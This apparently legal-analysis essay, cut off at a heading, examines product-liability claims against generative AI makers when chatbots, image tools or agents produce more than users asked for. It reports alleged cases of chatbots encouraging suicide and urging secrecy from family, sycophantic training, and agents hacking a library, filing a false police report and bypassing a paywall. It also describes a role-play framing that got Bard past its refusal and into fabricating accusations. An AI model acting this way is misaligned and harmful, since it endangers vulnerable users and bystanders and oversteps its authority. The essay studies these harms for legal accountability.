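# Design-Defect Liability When Generative AI Does More Than the User Asked

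## Design defects and outputs that go beyond the request

Product liability law lets people injured by a defective product recover money from the companies that made or sold it. In the United States it is mostly state tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and courts developed it around cars, bottles and machinery. Plaintiffs now bring the same claims against the makers of generative AI models, which write text, produce images and video, and increasingly work as agents that carry out tasks on computers. Many of the complaints concern something the user never asked for. One boy's parents allege that he went to a model for help with schoolwork and it encouraged him in his despair. In other instances, an image tool added nudity, or an agent entered a computer system that nobody had told it to enter. Whether the company must pay for the harm often depends on whether the model's design was defective.

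### What a plaintiff has to prove

Plaintiffs usually sue on two theories at once. In negligence, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, for instance by skipping tests that a careful developer would have run. Strict liability does not depend on how careful the company was, but plaintiffs must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

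The classic statement of strict liability is section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The Restatements are summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and they bind a court only if it adopts them. Section 402A, which dates from 1965, makes a seller liable for physical harm from a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer", even if the seller took all possible care, and even if the injured person never bought anything from it. The seller must be in the business of selling such products, and the product must reach the user without substantial change. The vast majority of states have adopted the section, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a torts casebook.

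Catherine Sharkey's *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) ties each step in this history to a new technology. The motor car led courts to let injured people sue manufacturers they had no contract with. Mass production then led courts to stop requiring proof of carelessness, because consumers could not see how goods were made, while the manufacturer could test them, insure against losses and spread the cost through its prices. Much of that reasoning fits a company that trains a model out of public view and offers it to millions of people.

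The Restatement (Third) of Torts, published in 1998, sorts product defects into three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design; Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture. A design defect is a fault in a product's plan, shared by every copy, that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. A warning defect is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks. Section 2(b) defines a design defect more narrowly than many courts do, because its test is whether a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the risk.

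Courts judge designs by two tests, sometimes in combination. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a reasonably foreseeable use. FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts* describes the 1998 revision's removal of this test as controversial. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, usually judged against a safer design that could have been used. Sharkey finds that most courts today apply some form of risk-utility, and that this brings strict liability for design close to negligence. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, also observe that a court that compares a design with its alternatives is partly examining how much care the maker took.

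One set of facts can support several claims. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with OpenAI's ChatGPT. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, his parents plead design defect and failure to warn, each in both strict liability and negligence. They also bring claims for unfair competition, wrongful death and survival (the claim their son could have brought had he lived). They do not plead a manufacturing defect.

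### What the early rulings decide

Most rulings on generative AI so far come from the pleading stage, before anyone has tested the evidence. When a defendant asks the judge to dismiss a complaint, the judge assumes that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and decides only whether the law would then provide a remedy. If the judge refuses to dismiss the complaint, the plaintiff can continue, but the same claim can still fail later before the judge or a jury.

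In the best-known example, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her son, who had used the companion app Character.AI, died by suicide. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss her strict-liability claim for defective design. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, stress that the court looked at how the system worked, including its default settings and lack of safeguards. The court did not decide whether the app was defective, and a jury may never decide. Character.AI and Google have settled two suits over the deaths of teenagers without admitting liability, The Nation (2026) reported. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026).

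The suits against OpenAI are further from an end. In February 2026 a California court in San Francisco coordinated twelve of them. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs blame a "sycophantic design" that reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. On 1 December the families were still contesting in that court whether the law can hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). Some apparent victories do not even address the strength of a pleading. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that a federal judge declined in April to pause another ChatGPT death suit because parallel proceedings in state court would not resolve all the claims.

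Social media litigation has gone a stage further. In March 2026 a California jury awarded $6 million to a woman who had used social media compulsively as a child, with Meta to pay 70% and Google the rest, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Those jurors had heard evidence about particular features of particular apps. Ulmer and colleagues, who practise at the law firm BakerHostetler, point out that once a case is allowed to continue, even a company that eventually wins may have to disclose its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments to the plaintiff's lawyers.

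### From the instruction to the output

Those design decisions affect several steps between the user's request and the reply. The developer, which trains the model, makes some of them, and the deployer, which offers the model in a service, makes others. Often one company is both. Suppose a user asks for a short birthday message to a brother he has not spoken to in years.

The service first joins his sentence to text he does not see, usually called a system prompt, which sets the model's role, tone and limits. If the system prompt instructs the model to keep people talking, the birthday message may come with questions about the quarrel and an offer to discuss it every evening. The Raines' case rests partly on such written rules. They allege that in May 2024, five days before releasing the model GPT-4o, OpenAI dropped a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to answer questions about self-harm. They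 say OpenAI replaced it with an instruction to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". Another rule prohibited the model from encouraging self-harm, and the parents argue that these rules contradicted each other. A developer can apply such rules through the system prompt, training, or both.

A preset is a ready-made setting, such as a persona, a visual style or a level of explicitness, that the user picks from a menu or receives by default. The menu shows one word, and the company decides how much that word adds to the request. In an August 2025 test of xAI's video tool Grok Imagine, a preset labelled "spicy" added nudity that the tester had not mentioned in the written prompt.

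The combined text then goes to the model, whose tendencies come from training. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) explain in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that developers first train a model to predict the next word across a vast body of text, much of it from the internet and too large for any staff to vet fully by hand. One widely used collection contained pages from a website that encouraged self-harm. A model with only this training will generally not decline a question. It continues the text in a plausible way, and on the internet a plausible continuation may be cruel, sexual or false. The developer chooses what goes into the collection and how strictly to filter it.

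Developers then train the model on a few thousand to a few million examples of instructions paired with good responses, which contractors often write. If the responses in these examples habitually do more than the instructions called for, the finished system will tend to do more as well. Afterwards, people rate the system's replies, and the developer adjusts it to produce more of the kind that score well. Raters tend to prefer agreement, which is one way systems develop sycophancy, defined by Gabison and Xian as giving the response an evaluator would prefer at the expense of a better answer. For example, the man with the estranged brother might get a message that takes his side in the quarrel.

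OpenAI encountered this problem in late April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o about a week after release. The company described the update as "overly supportive but disingenuous", according to Lawdragon's *The Attorney Who's Been Ahead of Big Tech for Decades* (2026). The update cannot have caused Adam Raine's death, because he died before its release, and his parents blame features that GPT-4o had from its launch. But the episode shows that a single change in training can alter replies across a whole service at once, even if users type the same things.

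The model calculates a probability for each possible next word. Software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Henderson and colleagues note that a model repeats itself if it always takes the most likely word, so developers allow some randomness and choose how much. With enough users, even a reply that occurs once in ten thousand draws will reach someone. Gabison and Xian list this variability among the weaknesses of agents, since the same prompt can produce different behaviour on different trials.

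Many services also run a classifier, a separate model that checks a request, output or action and can block it. The company decides what the classifier looks for and the confidence level required to block something. A classifier built to catch explicit images will let through a paragraph advising a lonely person to trust nobody else. Training a model to refuse certain requests also leaves gaps. In 2023, Google's chatbot Bard declined to say what Peter Henderson, one of the three researchers, had been accused of. When the question began with "Be a great private investigator", Bard produced detailed, false allegations against him.

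With an agent, there is one more stage, in which software carries out the model's text as a command. Permissions granted by the developer, the deployer or the user determine which accounts, files and websites the agent can reach. Gabison and Xian observe that it is impractical to spell out every contingency when delegating a task. The agent has to fill the gaps, and if it is designed to favour finishing the job over stopping to ask, it will sometimes take steps the user would have forbidden.

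### Three kinds of excess output

Excess output is content, advice or action that goes beyond what a reasonable person giving that instruction would have been asking for. Much useful material is not excess even though the user did not literally request it. Someone who asks for a bread recipe also wants the oven temperature, and someone who asks for a horror story is implicitly asking for some bloodshed.

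Escalated content stays on the subject of the request but makes it more intense, usually more sexual or violent, as with the nudity in the Grok Imagine test. Long role-play is harder to judge. The Nation describes how Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, was drawn "further and further" into sexualised role-play with Character.AI's bots before she took her own life. Each reply in such an exchange may go only slightly past the message before it, so a court will see much more excess if it compares the last reply with the first request than if it compares neighbouring messages. Her age also matters, because a reasonable reading of a message depends on whether a child or an adult wrote it.

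Unrequested advice or encouragement pushes the user towards a belief or a decision. The Raines allege that ChatGPT offered to write the first draft of their son's suicide note and urged him to keep his thoughts from his family. The evidence will often be less direct. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of the boy's sessions with ChatGPT. He believes the conversations persuaded his son that someone of his character was bound to suffer. A court needs the full transcript, in order, to determine who introduced the theme and who kept returning to it, because the word count doesn't show either.

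Unauthorised action is specific to agents. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists examples: agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach vote-count data from the state of Georgia. The groups are seeking an injunction under California's unfair competition law, so their suit is not a product-liability claim. But the incidents show that unauthorised actions often harm bystanders, who neither bought nor used the model.

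False answers are a related but separate fault. When asked about accusations against Mark Lemley, another of the three researchers, an older version of ChatGPT generated a false statement that he had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. The output answered the question but was wrong, and the usual legal claim for that is defamation.

### Obeying a harmful request

A model can also cause harm by doing exactly what its user wants. Henderson and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that early versions of GPT-4 readily answered a request for step-by-step instructions on laundering money. In such a case, the complaint against the developer is that the model should have refused. The developer will respond that most of the blame lies with the user, who wanted something harmful and asked for it. That defence is weaker when the output goes beyond the request, because the user's instruction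 was ordinary and the harmful part came from the system.

Reducing one problem can also make the other worse. Training a model to follow instructions more closely should reduce what it adds unasked, but Henderson and colleagues warn that it also makes the model more likely to follow harmful instructions. Training it to refuse dangerous requests does little to prevent unrequested additions, since an ordinary request gives it no reason to refuse. A company's record on one problem is therefore weak evidence about its record on the other.

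Actual conversations mix compliance and excess. When Adam Raine asked ChatGPT about suicide methods, its answers were compliance, but its alleged offer to draft a note was excess. The same distinction matters in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. This defense is more convincing against a claim that a chatbot gave information to a man who hid his purpose than against a claim of encouragement, since a chatbot can hardly encourage a plan that never appears in the conversation. Whether ChatGPT supplied information or encouraged him depends on the individual messages.

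### The excess rate and the choice of a design claim

A single bad reply reveals little about a model's design. The excess rate, which is the share of ordinary requests that the design answers with excess output, is more informative. A tester who sends *N* ordinary requests and judges *k* of the replies excessive estimates the rate as *r* = *k*/*N*. At a hypothetical rate of 1 in 10,000, a service that answers ten million requests a day would produce about 1,000 excess outputs daily. A user who sends 50 requests would have a chance of 1 − (1 − *r*)^50, or about 0.5%, of seeing at least one, so nearly everyone who tried the product would say it worked properly.

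Measuring rates this low takes a large sample. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs roughly 30,000 randomly chosen requests without one excessive reply. Running the plaintiff's prompt again and getting a harmless answer proves almost nothing. Averages can also mislead, because a design may work well for recipes and homework but badly in long conversations with people in distress. Much will depend on which requests a court accepts as ordinary and whether it lets a plaintiff measure the rate among users like the one who was hurt.

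Plaintiffs usually plead excess output as a design defect, mainly because the excess rate is a property of the design. The Texas Supreme Court distinguished manufacturing defects from design defects in *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), which CALI reprints. The rear axle assembly of a nearly new pickup truck had come apart, and a jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded the owner $215,380. The court ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jury whether the truck deviated from Ford's "specifications or planned output". It held that a failure alone does not prove a defect and that the plaintiff has to identify the deviation.

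The model that produces a harmful reply normally has exactly the same parameters as the one that answered many other people harmlessly that day, unlike a cracked bottle, which differs from the bottles beside it. The random sampling that made the replies differ is also part of the design. The Raines accordingly allege that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" and that their son's death "was not a glitch or unforeseen edge case".

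A plaintiff could instead argue that a reply forbidden by the developer's published rules departs from the "planned output", and so resembles a manufacturing defect. This would help the plaintiff considerably, because Texas requires proof of a safer alternative design for a design claim but not for a manufacturing claim. Under *Ledesma*, however, the deviation must be in the product's "construction or quality", and a rule against bad replies describes what the developer hoped for more than how it built the model. If breaking such a rule were enough, almost any product failure would count as a manufacturing defect, which the Texas court was trying to prevent.

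The manufacturing label fits better when the fault is limited to one installation, such as a corrupted file or a server that failed to load the classifier. Updates raise a different problem, because Section 2 of the Third Restatement judges a product as it was at the time of sale or distribution. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful later. A plaintiff therefore has to establish which version of the model, with which hidden instructions and settings, was running on the day of the conversation, and the company holds those records.

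## Whether a chatbot and its output count as a product

Strict liability applies only to products. If a company persuades the judge that its chatbot is a service, or that the harm came from ideas alone, the strict liability claim fails before anyone compares the design with a safer one. The injured person can still sue for negligence, which also covers services. The company can try to end the case just as early by arguing that the First Amendment protects the output as speech, or by invoking Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from liability for other people's information.

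### A mushroom book and a navigation chart

Courts first faced this question in cases about printed works. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and eating wild mushrooms. They sued the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against them. It treated the physical book as a product, but not the ideas in it. The court reasoned that strict liability had developed for tangible goods, and that authors might withhold useful ideas if they were liable, even without fault, whenever a reader was harmed by acting on one.

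Ten years earlier, the same court had reached the opposite result for a chart. *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1981) arose from the 1964 crash of an airliner approaching Las Vegas, which killed everyone on board. Jeppesen had drawn the approach chart from government data, and every figure on it was correct. But the chart showed the approach from above and from the side in two drawings of the same size, one at five times the scale of the other. A pilot who glanced at both could misjudge the plane's height. The court upheld a finding that the chart was defective.

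The judges in *Winter* compared the chart to a compass and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. A pilot relies on a chart as an instrument, without questioning it. The judges added that software might belong with the chart if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed", but that remark is not binding because the case did not involve software.

A chatbot can be either an instrument or a source of ideas. Someone who photographs a mushroom and asks whether it is safe is using an instrument, while someone who asks for the arguments about assisted dying wants ideas. Excess output often looks more like the faulty chart, because the user's complaint is that the system did not do the job it was given. The comparison is weaker for a companion app, because its job is to keep up an absorbing conversation and a disturbing reply may do that well.

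### The argument over services

The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Electricity and some other items also qualify if people distribute and use them in much the same way. Under that definition, a company can reasonably argue that its chatbot is a service, because the system composes each reply for one person and the company keeps running and altering it for as long as the customer uses it. Law professor Eric Goldman goes further in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, arguing that product liability is for physical goods and should never cover anything intangible.

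Limiting products to tangible things would be a clear rule, but it does not reflect why courts adopted strict liability. The mass-production argument that Sharkey describes applies whether or not a product is tangible. The EU has avoided the dispute by legislating that software is a product.

American judges have split on whether software is a product. In 2023 a California state judge found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product", though without considering its recommendation algorithms. The same year, a federal judge in California compared particular features of social media apps, one by one, to tangible goods. A Florida trial court had already held in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022) that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who alleged that the app distracted drivers. His claim was about how the app worked rather than any ideas it conveyed.

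The suits against OpenAI have not settled whether a chatbot or its output is a product either. Murphy (2026) granted coordination in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The title seems to assume that ChatGPT is a product, but the order concerned where the cases would proceed and did not decide that question.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida gave the first detailed treatment of a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), decided on 21 May 2025. Judge Anne Conway took the facts from the complaint of Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk with "Characters". Users can create their own by entering a name and a description, but according to the complaint even these depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. Characters stutter,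 appear to type, and often insist that they are real people. The app was rated for ages 12 and up until August 2024.

Sewell talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother alleges that he was addicted within a couple of months. He left the school basketball team and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and suspected social media. His parents took away his phone on 23 February 2024. Five days later he found the phone and told the character Daenerys that he would come home to her. When he asked what she would say if he could come home right now, the chatbot replied, "please do my sweet king". He died by suicide that day.

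The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service rather than a product. Conway began with the older rule that courts generally do not treat ideas, images and words as products, and cited three decisions that followed it. In *Watters v. TSR*, a mother blamed the game Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide. In *Wilson v. Midway Games*, a mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. In *James v. Meow Media*, the families of school shooting victims blamed games, films and websites for the shooting. All three claims failed because the alleged harm came from what the material expressed.

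Conway then contrasted *Brookes* with those cases and divided Garcia's allegations into those about content, such as the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide, and those about design. The design allegations were that the company did not confirm users' ages, provided no reporting mechanism, gave users no way to exclude indecent content, and had programmed the characters with human mannerisms. She wrote that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". She therefore treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in it rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app".

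The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. Conway allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge, on behalf of young men, a law against selling them beer. But the company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Conway said the defendants had not explained how the two were alike.

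Conway reasoned that speech has to express something, and she doubted that anyone was expressing anything through Character.AI's output. She drew this doubt from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's 2024 opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about social media moderation. Barrett had asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice if a platform leaves it to a language model to decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked similar "at this stage" and was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech. She did not hold that it wasn't speech, and she had no occasion to decide how much protection it would receive if it were.

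The judge dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and Google remained a defendant as an alleged maker of a component. The case settled before trial. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that a filing of 7 January 2026 showed a settlement with the company, its two founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. The agreement was "in principle" and its terms are not public, according to Fortune (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case. The best-known ruling on the subject is therefore a preliminary order by one trial judge, which no appeals court reviewed and other judges need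 not follow.

### Which side excess output falls on

Conway's line is hard to apply to an unrequested message. An unprompted sexual remark consists of words, but it also results from choices about training, filtering and settings. Her causal reasoning does not separate the words from the design choices, since every output is possible only because somebody designed the system. The same was true of the video game in *Wilson*, where the plaintiff lost. If causation were enough to make an output a matter of design, no output would count as expression.

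A narrower reading explains the order better. Under it, the test is whether the plaintiff can describe the fault, and a way to fix it, without asking the court to condemn an idea. A fix that leaves the same material available to an adult who wants it suggests a design claim. If the only fix is to stop the system from ever expressing a certain thought, the claim is about expression. The table applies this reading to Garcia's allegations and to some features she did not raise.

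| What the plaintiff attacks | Likely side | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No check on users' ages | App | Conway listed it; the feature carries no message |
| No way to report a conversation | App | Conway listed it, and the fix removes no content |
| No control for excluding indecent content | App | Conway listed it; adults could leave the control off |
| Stuttering and other human mannerisms | App, but contestable | Conway listed them, though a novelist would call them style |
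| An explicit setting as the default | Probably app | The company chooses it before any conversation begins |
| Training that rewards agreement | Unsettled | It is a design choice that takes effect only through words |
| The sexual or suicidal message itself | Expression | The objection is to what the words mean |

Defaults give plaintiffs their best argument on escalated content. When the "spicy" preset in Grok Imagine added nudity to an ordinary request, a critic could object to the preset without objecting to nudity, because a user who wanted nudity could still have asked for it. Age checks are even easier to classify as product features, but they help less with claims about unrequested content. They would have kept a 14-year-old away from sexual conversations but would not have protected an adult who received the same unrequested reply.

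Encouragement of suicide is harder to classify. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), in a University of Minnesota law journal, recounts the last conversation of Zane Shamblin, who told ChatGPT at about four in the morning that it was time to end his life. ChatGPT replied with an affectionate farewell that told him he "did good". His family can object to that sentence, which makes the claim resemble *Watters*. Or they can object that the service kept producing conversation after a user had announced his imminent death, when it could have stopped and directed him to a crisis line. Conway allowed that sort of complaint about a missing safeguard. But a jury would hear the same transcript in either case, and would remember the sentence rather than the missing safeguard.

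The excess rate can help distinguish a claim about the design from a claim about the output. A plaintiff who shows that one design adds sexual material when answering ordinary requests ten times as often as another has evidence about the design. A plaintiff with little more than one appalling message is closer to suing over the message. But calculating the rate still requires someone to judge the content of the output, by deciding which additions are harmful enough to count. A court might count nudity, for example, but not unwanted recipe tips.

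Goldman thinks that any attempt to separate defects in an app from the ideas in it fails. He calls the line "illusory" because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He is right that the categories overlap, but courts have tolerated this overlap since *Jeppesen*, where the fault in the chart was also a fault in how it presented information, and the fix was to redraw it without suppressing any fact.

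### The free-speech objection and the replies to it

The First Amendment restrains the government, but it matters in a private suit because a court that orders a company to pay damages for speech is using government power. The Supreme Court established this in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel case. Critics of Conway's order fear that large verdicts would have the same effect as censorship.

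The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, asked the court to let the defendants appeal at once. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that the rights at stake belong to people and that no one is claiming rights for the chatbot itself. According to FIRE, developers make expressive decisions when they train and tune a model, and users add their own expression to the output by steering the conversation. FIRE adds that courts protect the process of making speech as well as the finished work, so separating a model's design from its output should not remove the protection. It also warns that early rulings on a new technology tend to last, citing *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), whose broad reading of Section 230 hundreds of courts later adopted.

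*Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, focuses on Conway's reasoning and contends that *Brown* already answers the question. Chatbot output communicates ideas through characters and dialogue, as video games do, and the user's part in shaping it makes no difference, since readers of choose-your-own-adventure books shaped those stories too. The paper also argues that Barrett's opinion addressed a different issue, how platforms rank or remove posts that other people wrote, and that it was odd for Conway to ask whether the company had made an editorial choice after resting the defence on the users' right to receive speech.

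This criticism of the speech ruling is persuasive. Barrett wrote only for herself and was raising questions, and a reader can find an idea in a sentence whether or not a person intended it. An appeals court could well have held that Character.AI's output is speech. Even then, Garcia's design claims might have survived, because people recover damages for libel and fraud, which also consist of speech. A claim about missing age checks or content controls also concerns something other than what the characters express, although Goldman regards those features as part of the developer's expression too.

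In his response to the May order, he also argued that an app could not be defective for lacking age checks, because the Constitution forbids compulsory age checks online. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring such checks on websites with a large share of sexual material (*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*), so the argument no longer works for that kind of content.

The interests that FIRE describes are also weaker when a chatbot produces more than the user asked for. It is hard to see a sexual or suicidal remark as the user's expression when the user did nothing to invite it. The developer could claim the remark as its own expression, but its published rules will often forbid such remarks, and few companies would want to tell a jury that they meant it. The listener's right remains, because people are entitled to come across ideas they did not ask for. But that right counts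 for more against a rule that bans a topic than against a design that limits the topic to users who ask for it.

Rulings in 2026 have left the question open. In August a federal judge in California told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what a child will find interesting are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. That case, which is on appeal, concerns the selection of other people's posts. In September a federal judge in Minnesota let the state enforce a law against "nudification" tools while xAI challenges it. He called the constitutional issues complex and postponed ruling on them, Gizmodo reported. In the suit over the Florida State University shooting, a victim's widow is contesting OpenAI's claim that the First Amendment protects it, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI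 In Shooting Suit*.

### Section 230 and output that nobody requested

Section 230 provides that an online service is not the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but not Meta. The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, so a company that helped to create the harmful material loses this protection. Reason, a libertarian magazine that generally defends the statute, considers a chatbot the speaker of its own output. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that the statute does not cover such output.

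To use the defence, a company has to name someone else who provided the information. It could name the people who wrote the training data, arguing that a chatbot only remixes what others wrote. According to a Daily Journal article on defamation by chatbots, that argument should fail whenever the false statement did not exist before the chatbot produced it. The article draws on law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also speak by rearranging words they have met before, and that this has never excused a libel. The defence would be stronger for a chatbot that searched the web and repeated a page word for word.

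The other candidate is the user, depending on what he asked for. Suppose a man pastes in a letter that falsely accuses his brother of theft and asks the chatbot to correct the spelling. The accusation is his. If he instead asks for a nasty post about his brother and the chatbot makes up the theft, the company is responsible at least "in part", because the user asked for an attack but the company's system invented the false claim. If he asks for a birthday message and the chatbot adds the theft anyway, only the company can be responsible, because the user provided none of the harmful content.

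In a long conversation, it can be hard to tell whether the user or the chatbot introduced a theme. In *Garcia*, Sewell was the first to write of coming home in the final exchange, and a company could say that he had brought it up. Yet in an earlier exchange, the character asked him, unprompted, to promise to ignore the romantic interest of other women. A court would have to go through the transcript line by line. Judge Conway did not have to, because her order does not discuss Section 230.

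The closest ruling on generated material, *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns advertising. Investors had lost money on Chinese penny stocks that scammers promoted on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool generates additional text, images and video from an advertiser's message. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in March to apply Section 230's liability shield. Seeborg wrote that the tool would not have produced the wording without "inspiration from the scammers", but that the wording was "still the creation of Meta". Goldman reads this to mean that Section 230 may not protect anything new that a model adds, as opposed to what it copies from the user or its sources.

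On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*. Those plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' ads, and he held that Section 230 covers spreading other people's content. Together, the rulings draw a clear distinction that helps plaintiffs in excess-output cases, because Meta lost Section 230 protection in the other case by adding to what a user had requested.

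*Bouck* is still a fragile precedent. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, who wrote about it for the law firm Katten, stress that the ruling came at the pleading stage, without findings of fact. In June Seeborg dismissed the case on another ground. The plaintiffs had gotten past Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to write the ads, but that argument turned the case into a suit over false statements that led people to buy securities, and a federal statute bars such suits under state law. That statute would not bar product claims over a death or an injury.

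No court appears to have held in 2026 that Section 230 protects a chatbot's own output, and some defendants have not raised the argument. In July a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robert Starbuck to proceed with a defamation claim against Google over a series of invented crimes. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google*, lists Google's three grounds for dismissal as damages, publication and malice. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes judges as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 at the pleading stage when AI tools allegedly contributed to the unlawful content.

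Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer in Oklahoma, told Fortune (2025) that courts would keep extending Section 230 as far as they could, and noted that some had excused companies whose algorithms were "content neutral". Those courts were dealing with tools that sorted or delivered what others had written, whereas a generative model generates text itself. This difference could weaken a developer's argument that its model is neutral because it treats every prompt alike. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to expressly exclude AI from Section 230, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

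The defence has also lost some of its practical value. Masnick and Beadon (2026), in *section 230*, a collection of Techdirt posts, report that the Ninth Circuit held in August that the statute is a defence against liability, not an immunity from suit. Mike Masnick thinks the decision is badly wrong and argues that the law was meant to end weak cases as early as possible. A developer in California may now have to hand over its training and testing records before it finds out whether the defence applies.

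The suits over Grok may produce the first direct ruling, though on facts that are less favourable to plaintiffs. Ashley St. Clair, who is suing xAI over sexual deepfakes of herself, pleads that whatever Grok generates is "xAI's own creation", The Verge reported. Three teenagers from Tennessee allege that Grok turned their photographs into sexual abuse images. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) singles out their case as a test of the statute. In such cases, somebody other than the victim typically asks for the image, so xAI can point to that person as the source of at least the idea, which it could not do if a preset or a model had added the nudity by itself.

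## What an ordinary consumer expects the model to do

Once a court accepts that a chatbot or image tool is a product, the injured person has to show that its design was defective. The consumer-expectations test seems to suit cases of excess output, because the user expected what they asked for and the system did something more dangerous. California courts, which are hearing many of the suits against AI companies, let a jury apply the test only if people know from ordinary experience how safe the product should be.

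### From section 402A to *Barker*

The test comes from comment i, an explanatory note to section 402A. Under that comment, a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect, given what the community generally knows about it. The drafters wanted to protect sellers of sugar, butter and liquor, whose health risks were well known.

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the California Supreme Court made the consumer-expectation test more favourable to injured people. Ray Barker, a stand-in operator with little training, was lifting lumber on sloping ground with a high-lift loader when the load began to tip. He jumped from the loader and was hit by falling lumber. The trial judge told the jury that Barker could win only if the loader was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and the jury found for the manufacturer. The Supreme Court reversed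 and gave plaintiffs two alternative ways to prove a design defect. The first is to show that the product "failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect" in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The second compares the design's risks with its benefits, and a design can fail this test even if it meets consumer expectations.

The court traced the first branch to the law of warranty. A company that puts a product on the market implicitly represents that it will safely do the job it was built for. A plaintiff who relies on that representation can often prove a defect from the circumstances of the accident, without identifying the part that failed. This helps considerably in a suit against a model's developer, since even the developer may not know which part of the training produced a particular reply.

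### The limit in *Soule*

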